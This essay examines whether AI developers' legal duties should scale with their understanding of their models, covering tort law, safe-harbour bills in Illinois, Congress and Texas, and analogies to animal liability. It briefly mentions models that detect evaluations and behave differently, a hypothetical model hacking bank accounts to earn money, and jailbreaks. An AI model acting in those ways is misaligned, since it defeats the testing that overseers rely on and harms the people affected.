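# Should an AI developer's legal duties depend on how well it understands its model?

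## What it means to understand a model, and how law can depend on it

The companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only partly understand them. A developer can read every line of the code that trained a model, and every number stored inside it, and still fail to foresee what the model will do for a particular user. Usually no harm follows. But when a model's advice injures someone, or an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, a court has to decide whether the developer's ignorance excuses the developer, counts against it, or has no bearing. Legislators face the same choice when they write rules in advance, and what they choose may affect how hard developers look for problems.

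Every frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These companies are still unsure of the real risks and, under light federal regulation in the United States, decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

### Why the maker of a model can fail to predict it

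Ordinary software does what a programmer told it to do. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody wrote that feature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and contrasts it with a model that summarises a financial document, because nobody can say precisely why the model chose one word over another.

The difference lies in how developers make the model. They begin with a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to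 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the next stage, post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer, or correct answers where they can check them, as in mathematics. They alternate this training with tests until the results meet their specification.

The people who build a model know a good deal about it. They know what they trained it to do, which for a language model is at first to predict the next word. They also know the data and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott starts from much the same list in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, then turns to how all of this produces a given piece of behaviour, which remains unexplained.

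Developers can have a model's code and weights without understanding how it works. In one case, researchers trained a small model to do addition as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They had the code and weights all along, but worked out only in retrospect that the model had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking a signal into waves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount the case in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to work out how networks compute. They write that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

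Researchers often compare building language models to gardening. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg says that you can water and weed, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The comparison fits the science better than the law, because a developer chooses the architecture, data, training algorithm, tests and release date. A court can examine those choices even if it cannot establish why a model gave a particular answer.

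### Knowing a danger, testing widely, understanding the mechanism

Understanding a model, in the broad sense, means being able to predict and explain what it will do, based on its internal workings, tests of its behaviour, or both. In arguments about liability, "understanding" has at least three different meanings.

A developer may know of a particular danger without understanding how the model works, for example because a tester saw the model give instructions for making a poison or because a customer complained. Amodei points out that the only way to discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, is by trial and error. A developer that has found one may not know why it works or how many others exist.

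A developer may also have tested the model's behaviour widely. Quanta Magazine likens this to behavioural psychology, since researchers vary the prompts and watch the responses. The value of this testing depends on evaluation coverage, the share of relevant situations and dangers that the tests represent. With high coverage a developer can predict a good deal, much as an insurer predicts accidents without explaining any single one. The predictions are weak for situations that nobody thought to test, and weaker still if the model behaves differently under test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reported that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Amodei compares using outward behaviour to detect deception with asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answer might be informative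 but should not be relied on heavily.

Another kind of understanding, closer to neuroscience, concerns the model's internal mechanism. Interpretability evidence is evidence about a model that comes from studying its internal computations. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for this kind of understanding. They say that a person understands how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Current methods only partly meet this standard for large models.

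One of their examples shows that a model can do well on a test without having a sound mechanism. Some image models identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would score well on a test made up of anglers' snapshots, and its developer would have no warning that it might fail on a fish in open water. Someone who examined the network and found it responding to fingers would see that risk.

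A company can have any one of these without the others. It can learn of a danger from a customer's email without running any tests. It can run thousands of tests and miss the one danger that matters. Its researchers can trace how a model plans a rhyme, as Anthropic's have, without learning whether the same model would help a poisoner. Lawyers would also prove each one differently. They would use the email to show that the company knew of the danger, and compare its test records with what other developers do to show coverage. To show that it understood the mechanism, they would need expert testimony, and the experts might disagree.

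### The legal terms

In the United States, the law on injuries is mostly tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. A *duty of care* is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, and *negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take that care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove: that the defendant owed a duty, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a legally recognised injury. *Foreseeability* limits liability, so a defendant is typically liable for injuries it could reasonably anticipate but not for remote ones.

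Much of the difficulty with AI concerns foreseeability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who asks a model to make money and a model that tries to do so by hacking into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, but the possibility was arguably foreseeable, since one can anticipate a kind of harm without predicting the specific act. They describe foreseeability as pliable and note that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay.

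*Actual knowledge* is what the developer in fact knew about a danger. *Constructive knowledge* is what the law treats it as knowing because a competent developer would have found it out. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) covers both. Its test for a manufacturer's negligent failure to warn is whether the manufacturer "knew or reasonably should have known" of the danger. Constructive knowledge can bring a duty to look for dangers. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (2024), jurors may hear that a defendant in control of property must make reasonable inspections for unsafe conditions, so an owner who never looked may still count as having known. A developer that never tests its model is in a rather similar position.

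*Strict liability* makes defendants pay for harm they caused, however careful or ignorant they were. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and to sellers of defective products. Whether it applies to AI models is unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts were hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also found little case law on whether software is a product, and courts most often held that it isn't unless it is part of a physical object.

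Strict liability can also depend on what was known. In the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician with lung disease sued makers of asbestos products. The court held that the makers could defend against a failure-to-warn claim with evidence that the risk was neither known nor knowable given the science of the day. The majority reasoned that a manufacturer would otherwise become the insurer of everyone who used its product. This standard is still harsher than negligence. A manufacturer whose own tests contradicted the rest of the scientific community might have acted reasonably in giving no warning, and so defeat a negligence claim, yet remain strictly liable for a danger that other scientists knew about. California jurors apply a version of this test today. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025),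 they decide whether the risk was known or knowable in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge.

Some kinds of criminal and civil liability require more than carelessness. For these, a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove *scienter*, a guilty state of knowledge or intent, which in securities fraud can mean an intent to deceive. *Recklessness* falls between knowledge and negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains it with the example of a patron who puts a glass on the ledge of a rooftop restaurant. The patron is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk that the glass will fall and hit someone, and negligent if he is unaware of that risk but a reasonable person would have been aware of it, even though the act and the injury are the same.

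The side with the *burden of proof* must convince the court, and loses if it cannot. This is usually the plaintiff, but courts can shift the burden to the defendant. Under one California test for defective design, for example, the manufacturer has to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. If neither side can explain why a model did what it did, the case may depend on which side has the burden.

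Black's Law Dictionary defines a *safe harbour* as a provision that "affords protection from liability or penalty" (quoted in Davies, 2026, *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*). To qualify for one, an AI developer might have to meet testing and disclosure requirements. Without one, a developer that has complied with every regulation can offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find it negligent.

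### Two developers with the same flaw

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model that answers questions about medicines, and both models have the same flaw. Most of their answers are sound, but if a user mentions kidney disease early in a long conversation and asks about a dose much later, the model fails to account for the disease and recommends a dangerous dose. Alder tests its model before release, finds the flaw and documents it. It then adds a fix that works in most cases, publishes its results and releases the model. Birch releases its model without testing it, believing it works properly. Months later, one user of each model follows its dangerous advice and ends up in hospital.

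At least five rules are on offer, and they sort the two companies differently.

- If developers are liable for known dangers only, Alder is exposed, because it had a written record of the flaw. Birch owes nothing unless the injured user can prove wilful blindness, meaning that Birch strongly suspected a flaw and deliberately avoided confirming it.
- A rule that protects testers reverses this. Alder tested and disclosed, so a safe harbour shields it from some or all of the claim, while Birch faces whatever liability the ordinary law imposes.
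- Where developers answer for what they should have found, Birch is liable if a competent developer would have tested long conversations and caught the flaw. Alder knew already, so its case turns on whether a partial fix and a published report amounted to reasonable care.
- With a release condition, a developer must make a showing before it may lawfully deploy a model. Birch has nothing to show and may not release, and its user never sees the bad advice. Alder may release only if its evidence meets the standard, and a fix that sometimes fails might not.
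- Strict liability, in its pure form, makes both companies pay. Alder's report and Birch's ignorance change nothing about that.

### More knowledge can mean more liability or less

The legal effect of Alder's report depends on which of the five rules applies. If liability follows knowledge, the report is the injured user's best evidence, but if the law protects testers, the same report helps Alder qualify for the safe harbour. The idea that a developer's duties should "scale with understanding" could therefore mean that a developer who understands its model better should face more liability, or that it should face less.

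Existing law already includes duties that rise with knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on culpability for AI systems, notes that negligence law requires more care from people with more than ordinary skill or knowledge. Plaintiffs can also use a company's internal safety reports to prove what it knew. This is intuitively fair, because whoever knows of a danger is usually best placed to prevent it, and ignoring a known danger seems worse than being unaware of it.

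The version in which liability falls as understanding grows would mostly need new legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could specify that investigating and documenting risks counts as evidence that a developer was not negligent. Otherwise, they argue, ordinary negligence law might discourage companies from looking for risks.

A single statute could contain both versions without contradiction, because they can apply to different dangers. Wide testing could reduce a developer's liability for dangers its tests missed, while finding a particular danger and failing to address it could increase its liability for that danger. Alder would then get credit for its testing but would still have to defend the quality of its fix. If a statute used only the word "understanding", a court would have to guess which version was meant.

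Lawmakers can also impose the same duty regardless of how well a company understands its technology. American lenders that refuse someone credit must give specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator that enforces this requirement, announced that lenders could not excuse a breach by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes the announcement and notes that the regulator had been more accommodating under the previous administration. O'Shaughnessy suggests that such requirements may lead lenders to favour models they can interpret. A release condition would put similar pressure on AI developers, because a lack of understanding would limit what they could put on the market, even if no one had yet been harmed.

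## The view that developers should answer only for dangers they knew about

The narrowest of the five rules makes developers liable only for dangers they knew about. Under it, Alder would have to defend itself in court, while Birch, which never looked for dangers, would usually owe nothing. Courts have applied versions of this rule for more than two hundred years, and there are serious arguments for it, even though this result looks backwards at first.

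### The case for the rule

One argument is that people are often not to blame for harm they cause unknowingly. If a host serves peanuts to a guest whose allergy nobody had mentioned, the host has done harm, but hardly anyone would call it wrongdoing. The philosopher Gideon Rosen defended a strong version of this idea in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He argued that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance was their own fault, meaning that they had earlier knowingly failed to do something they should have done. If the same holds for companies, a court should hesitate to condemn one when nobody who worked there suspected the flaw.

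A developer that knows its model recommends dangerous doses to kidney patients can retrain it, add a warning, block questions about dosage or postpone the release. If the developer is unaware of the flaw, it can only search more widely, and with a general-purpose model that search has no natural end, because users can type anything. The threat of a lawsuit could not have led anyone to remove a danger that was impossible to find.

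Liability for unknown dangers could also keep useful models from the public. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* describes an industry push to avoid open-ended liability, on the ground that it could slow the development or deployment of advanced AI. Much of a model's value goes to its users rather than to the developer as revenue. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than damage. Jurors who have just heard about terrible injuries may also overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. It is a narrower question what the company knew on the day of release, and its lawyers can try to answer that in advance.

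These arguments support different amounts of protection for developers. The point about precautions justifies protecting them only from liability for dangers they could not have found, which is as far as the California court went in protecting manufacturers in the asbestos case. It does not cover Birch, which could have found its flaw by trying some long conversations. Protecting Birch as well requires the argument from blame or the argument from cost.

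### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

In February 2026 an Illinois senator filed a bill that came close to writing this view into law, at least for disasters. Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered only frontier models, meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. It limited liability only for "critical harms". A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled in one of two ways:

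- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

A developer would escape liability for such a harm if it had not "intentionally or recklessly" caused it and had published two documents on its website. The first was a safety and security protocol, which the developer also had to follow before release. It had to summarise, at a high level, how the developer tested for foreseeable critical harms, what results would count as a critical risk, how it reduced the danger and how it protected the model's weights from theft. It also had to cover whether and how outsiders would assess the model. The second document, due at release, was a transparency report summarising the test results and the steps taken in response. Developers could redact either document to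 protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information.

Under the bill, a developer needed neither document if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or in risks of critical harm between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The bill also set no minimum amount of testing and did not define "recklessly".

The threshold for critical harm could, oddly, make it harder for each victim to recover damages when a model hurt more people. If a model's autonomous hacking injured 60 people, ordinary law would apply, and the victims could win by proving negligence. If it injured 160, they would have to prove that the developer had acted recklessly or intentionally, provided it had met the publication requirements. A defender of the bill could answer that only disasters on this scale threaten a developer with ruin. That is true, but it is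 a reason to limit large debts, and the argument from blame gives no reason to treat the two accidents differently.

OpenAI supported the bill in April. A spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", since the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. Courts have not settled whether AI development belongs in the same class as activities like storing explosives. Gabriel Weil of Touro University raised an objection that applies either way, saying that developers would get near total protection from liability for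 extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

OpenAI changed its position within weeks. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, which *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes from the newsletter Transformer. She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the liability provision for an endorsement. The bill's official record, *AI Model Safety* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), shows three deadline extensions and no vote before the bill returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May. In July, the governor instead signed a law requiring large AI companies to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

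### The dog, the tiger and the camel

Long before software, courts had to decide who should pay when an apparently harmless animal hurt someone. In *Flanders v Goodfellow*, a decision of New York's highest court, Judge Halligan (2025) cites an 1816 case about a bull that gored a horse. The bull's owner was not liable for negligence without proof that he knew the animal "was accustomed to do mischief".

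Lawyers call this the scienter rule. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, restates it in a text that appears in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*. Owners are strictly liable if they know, or have "reason to know", that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from that tendency. Care is then no defence. An owner who knows that a dog bites and keeps it behind a good fence must still pay if it gets out and bites a neighbour. Applied unchanged to AI, the rule would make Alder pay for harm caused by the dosing flaw however hard it had worked on the fix.

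People also call this the "one-bite rule", which is misleading because an owner can know that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone. Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of model jury instructions with commentary, cites a 1936 case in which a woman bought a dog to watch her property and kept it chained during the day. The court took these acts as evidence that she knew it would probably bite. By the same reasoning, an injured person could point to a developer's safety filter as proof that the developer expected harm.

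The rule has never protected keepers of wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes even if it has been gentle for years. The American Law Institute defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A keeper's liability can therefore depend on how the animal is classified. Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* describes an English case in which a camel at a London zoo crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. An expert testified that camels everywhere are domestic animals that live under human control and carry loads. The zoo did not know that this camel was dangerous, and it was not liable.

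The argument therefore depends largely on whether a frontier model is more like a dog or a tiger. The scienter rule for dogs and cattle presumes that they are harmless, and people have lived with these species for thousands of years. Most conversations with a language model are harmless too, which supports the comparison with dogs. But each new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and its developer may discover some of them only after release, so experience with earlier models is weaker evidence about a new model than experience with dogs is about another dog.

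Even for dogs, most American states have moved away from the rule. Wisch and Conley (2025), in *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes*, count about 36 states with strict liability laws for dog bites. One reason for the change was that an owner's knowledge was hard to prove. Before Illinois passed its statute, an owner's lack of knowledge was an important defence, according to the *Survey of Illinois Law*. An Illinois appeals court, in an opinion reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, said that at common law a victim could not recover damages without proving that the animal had shown dangerous propensities by attacking someone before. The owner had the best information about the dog, but also had good reason to remember it as friendly.

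Illinois now requires a victim to prove only that the defendant's animal caused the injury, that nobody provoked it, and that the victim was behaving peaceably in a place where they had a right to be. Strict liability is narrower in Pennsylvania, where it covers only medical costs, and in Alabama, where it covers only incidents involving the owner's property, according to Justia's *Dog Bite Law*. In Illinois, though, the owner of a dog with no history of aggression must pay for its first bite, whereas under SB 3444 a developer that had published its two documents would have owed nothing for a hundred deaths unless it had caused them recklessly or on purpose.

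### Fraud, false claims and punitive damages

The requirement of knowledge has held up better in the law of fraud. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) shows how far it can protect someone who failed to look. The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into accounts that did not exist. After the scheme collapsed, the customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a proper audit would have revealed the president's rule that nobody else could open his mail, and that this would have exposed the fraud. The Court ruled for the auditors because the customers had alleged only negligence. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they had to show scienter, which the Court described as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most federal appeals courts have since accepted some forms of recklessness as enough.

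The False Claims Act, a federal statute against people who cheat the government out of money, has a broader definition of knowledge. A contractor acts "knowingly" if it has actual knowledge that a claim is false, or acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the contractor specifically intended to defraud the government. Congress wrote this definition in 1986, partly to reach contractors who avoided learning whether their claims were false. A defendant who loses generally owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

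Liability under the Act depends on the defendant's own state of mind. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers alleged that pharmacies had reported higher prices to government health programmes than they charged many of their customers. The pharmacies replied that a reasonable person could have read the pricing rules as allowing this. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the test was what the pharmacies themselves had believed. This makes it harder for a cynical company to rely on an excuse its lawyers thought of later, but it also makes it easier for a sincerely mistaken company to avoid liability.

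Fraud law is an imperfect guide for injury cases because it deals with statements. Someone who is unsure whether a statement is true can keep quiet or admit the doubt, so the law can reasonably limit fraud to people who knew their statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Releasing a model exposes other people to danger whatever the developer says about it. Scienter would matter more directly if Birch sold its model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had tested long conversations. Birch would know whether it had run those tests, even if it did not know about the flaw.

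Knowledge also matters for punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish a defendant and deter others. Courts generally award them only for malice or a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the fuel system's weakness, and they helped to prove that managers knew about it when the company sold the car without inexpensive improvements.

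In many states, dog-bite law now separates compensation from punishment. Dog Bite Law's *The Basics* explains that a victim can recover for an injury without proving what the owner knew, and that an owner who knew the dog was a biter may also have to pay punitive damages. This arrangement answers much of the argument from blame. If a developer deserves condemnation only when it knew of a danger, a court can require proof of that knowledge before punishing it. But the developer's ignorance does not by itself mean that the injured patient should pay the hospital bill.

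### The reward for not looking

The main objection to the rule is that a firm can reduce its liability by learning less. Each test Alder runs may uncover a danger it must then answer for. Birch runs no tests, so it avoids that risk and also saves the cost of testing. The rule creates this incentive, but whether real firms act on it is an empirical question.

New York's highest court accepted this reasoning about animals in 2025. Its earlier decision in *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006) concerned a carpenter who was injured by a breeding bull while repairing stalls in a dairy barn. Nobody had warned him about the bull, and he argued that the farmer should have restrained it because breeding bulls are dangerous in general. The court rejected his claim, holding that owners of domestic animals were liable only if they knew or should have known that the particular animal was vicious, and that victims could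 not sue for ordinary negligence. As Halligan later put it, this gave owners "little reason to familiarize themselves with any potential proclivities" that might lead to harm. The court overruled the bar on negligence claims, so victims in New York can now claim under the scienter rule, for negligence, or both. Even the old rule covered dangers that owners should have known about, so a rule limited to actual knowledge would give a developer even less reason to look for them.

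New York's case law between the two decisions also weakens the claim that a knowledge rule gives businesses certainty. *Bard* set a clear rule, but the state's courts soon began making exceptions, first for farm animals that wandered off the farm and later for veterinary clinics. In 2020 the court reasoned that clinics did not need the rule's protection because their expertise made them unusually well equipped to anticipate aggressive behaviour. An AI developer with its own research staff and full access to the model is more like a clinic than like a family that owns a dog.

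Defenders of SB 3444's approach reply that its standard includes recklessness. A developer that saw warning signs and pressed ahead would lose its protection, even if it wasn't certain what would happen. So would one that avoided the facts to the point of wilful blindness. In their view, the standard catches the worst conduct and spares companies that made honest mistakes.

### A developer that ran no tests

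Suppose Birch later trains a frontier model and never tests whether it will help people make weapons. Birch's managers believe it won't. A customer uses the model to make a nerve agent, and 150 people die.

The publication requirements in SB 3444 would be the first obstacle for Birch. It could not honestly publish a summary of its testing procedures if it had none, so it would lose the shield and face the ordinary law. But the bill set no minimum, so Birch could ask the model a few chemistry questions, publish a summary and argue that it had complied. If Birch had evaluated an earlier model, it might claim that it foresaw no material difference in the new one and needed no documents at all. A court could ask whether that expectation was reasonable, but Birch would have no test results from the new model to contradict it.

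Once the question of the documents was settled, the case would depend on the meaning of "recklessly". Illinois criminal law defines recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Civil courts often use a wider definition, which the US Supreme Court described in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). It also covers a risk so obvious that the defendant should have known of it. Under the criminal definition, the court would have to decide whether Birch's managers were aware of the risk and disregarded it. An engineer's email asking for weapons tests, together with a manager's refusal, might be enough to show recklessness. If nobody at Birch had ever raised the matter, there might be no evidence of it.

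The families could argue that everyone in the industry knows that frontier models might help to make weapons. Courts in animal cases have been wary of this kind of argument, which failed for the carpenter in *Bard* and for a man who sued over a ram in Washington State. In the ram case, *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, Chief Judge Siddoway (2015) considered whether general knowledge that rams are dangerous could replace knowledge about the particular ram, and the court held that it could not. A judge who reasoned the same way about AI would want evidence that Birch knew its own model might help to make weapons, and Birch had not tried to find out whether it could.

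The wider definition gives the families a much better chance. They could argue that the danger was obvious to any competent frontier developer, that the tests were cheap compared with a possible 150 deaths, and that skipping them showed indifference. Birch would then fall within the definition, but only because the court was judging it by what it should have realised rather than what it knew. Honest ignorance would therefore protect developers much less than the argument from blame suggests.

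The bill's text does not assign the burden of proof, which could decide the case under either definition. Birch's lack of records helps it if the families must prove recklessness, but hurts it if Birch must prove that it was not reckless.

Alder could be in a worse position than Birch. Suppose it tested a similar model extensively for weapons risks, found that the model occasionally gave useful help, added a safeguard that blocked most of that help, and released the model. Its files would show that it knew of a risk and accepted what remained. Alder could argue that the remaining risk was small and justified, and it might well win. But under the criminal definition, the families would already have much of the evidence they needed against Alder and almost none against Birch.

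## The view that developers who test and disclose should gain legal protection

In the nerve-agent case, the families could use Alder's own test records against it. Some lawyers and legislators want to protect developers that look for dangers and disclose what they find. Otherwise, they argue, a cautious legal department may tell the researchers to stop looking.

Legislatures can protect developers who test and disclose by granting them immunity from lawsuits, reducing their fines, keeping test results out of evidence, or telling courts to presume that these developers were careful. These options differ in how much they limit an injured person's ability to recover damages, and in whether they require developers to fix the problems they found.

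### Why finding a danger can cost the finder

Testing takes a developer staff time and computing, and the results may be used against it in court. Alder's report on the dosing flaw could expose the company to punitive damages as well as compensation, as Ford's crash tests did in the Pinto case.

Testing also saves money, because a developer that finds and repairs a flaw will injure fewer people. If the repair is cheap and complete, the developer has good reason to test even without special protection. That reason is weaker when the repair is expensive or only partial. Alder's fix works in most conversations but not all, so Alder still faces claims from the remaining failures and has documented that it knew about them.

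*Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, analyses the same problem for pollution. Companies that audit their own plants fear that regulators will use the findings against them. The law therefore has to influence both whether companies look for violations and whether they correct them. Heavy penalties for known violations encourage companies to correct them, but can also discourage companies from looking for violations in the first place.

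Another difficulty is that much of the benefit of disclosure goes to other people. Birch could read Alder's report and check its own model for the same flaw, and doctors could warn their kidney patients. Alder gains little from either, and its report also informs competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers. Businesses make a similar argument about sharing data on cyberattacks. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend liability safeguards for companies that share this data with federal agencies.

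American evidence law already offers similar protection for repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court. Many federal courts have declined to apply it to the investigation behind a repair, so jurors may see the investigation report even when the repair itself is excluded. The rule also would not keep out tests that Alder ran before anyone was hurt.

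The argument from testing costs justifies only limited protection. If testing leaves Alder worse off than Birch, a legislature could remove that disadvantage by keeping the test report out of any claim for punitive damages, and perhaps by offsetting the cost of the tests. Full immunity would also take away claims that the patient would have had if Alder had never tested. Supporters of full immunity need a further argument, such as the argument that liability keeps useful models off the market.

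### The RISE Act and disclosure in place of repair

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. The shield covered only errors that arose when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the model to serve a client. Alder could therefore be immune if a licensed pharmacist asked its model about a dose and passed on the answer, but the bill would not protect Alder if a patient at home asked the model directly.

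To qualify under the text of U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer had to provide:

- a public *model card*, which describes the sources of the training data, the evaluation methods, the model's performance and intended uses, its limitations and the steps taken to reduce risk;
- a public *model specification*, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden text that the model receives before a user types anything; and
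- clear documentation telling professionals about the model's known limitations and failure modes, and the uses it suits.

The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and had to justify each redaction in writing. The immunity did not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill preserved state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. Where the immunity applied, it overrode other state-law claims.

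The bill's premise is that an informed professional can often prevent the harm. A pharmacist who has read about Alder's dosing flaw can check the patient's kidney function before relying on the model. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) emphasised that professionals would keep their duty to verify a model's outputs and stand behind their advice. Under a comparable doctrine in American drug law, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctors. But that doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient can still sue over a contaminated batch, whereas the RISE Act would have shielded the developer from liability for the error itself.

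A developer that discovered a "new and material failure mode" had 30 days to update its documents, but could keep its immunity without fixing the model. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for harm that occurred after the deadline and was caused by the failure to update. If a patient was injured 20 days after the discovery, the developer would keep its immunity unless it had been reckless. This may be acceptable for a flaw that professionals can work around, but it is harder to defend for one they cannot easily spot, such as a plausible summary of a medical study that leaves out an important side effect.

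The bill also shows how a legal shield can reward disclosure without requiring adequate testing. A model card had to describe the developer's evaluation methods as rigorously as its competitors described theirs, but the bill, like SB 3444, set no minimum for the evaluations themselves. Birch could publish a candid card admitting that it had done very little testing and listing few failure modes because it had found so few. A court might still decide that releasing a medical model on that basis was reckless. Pharmacists might also refuse to use the model. The bill relies on such refusals to discipline developers, but pharmacists would need time to read the card and a better model to switch to.

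The American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker lists no cosponsors for the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* and no action after its introduction.

### The Texas defence for violations found by testing

Texas has enacted a defence for companies that test their AI systems. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It bans developing or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. The state's attorney general enforces these bans and can seek penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

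After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand a company's evaluation metrics and any known limitations of its system, so a company's tests could help the state build a case against it. To address this, the Act provides that a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to expose its weaknesses. The defence also covers violations that a company discovers through feedback from other people, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through internal review if it substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework.

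This defence does not require a developer to fix or disclose the violations it finds. Read literally, the Act would protect a company whose red team found a violation in a deployed system, even if the company filed the report away and changed nothing. That could remove the company's reason to fix the violation. The attorney general already cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so the defence adds most protection once a system is in use, when an unrepaired flaw can hurt someone.

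A different part of the Act does require correction. The attorney general must give a company written notice and then wait 60 days before suing. The state cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent another. A judge might infer from this procedure that legislators did not intend to let companies avoid it by producing an old test report. Or the judge might treat each day of use after the discovery as a new violation that no test had uncovered. Either reading would limit the defence in a way that its text does not.

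The defence may have less practical effect than its wording suggests, because most of the Act's bans on private companies depend on intent. A test might show that a recruitment system rejects women more often than men, but not whether the developer wanted that result, and under the Act a difference in outcomes is not enough by itself to prove intent. A company that did not intend to discriminate has not broken the ban on discrimination, so it does not need the defence. If it keeps using the system after seeing the results, a prosecutor could argue that it now intends them, and the company could then rely on the same test for its defence.

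The defence applies only when the state brings an enforcement action. Someone injured by Alder's dosing advice would sue under ordinary Texas injury law, where Alder could offer its testing as evidence of care but could not use this defence.

### Certification by an independent verifier

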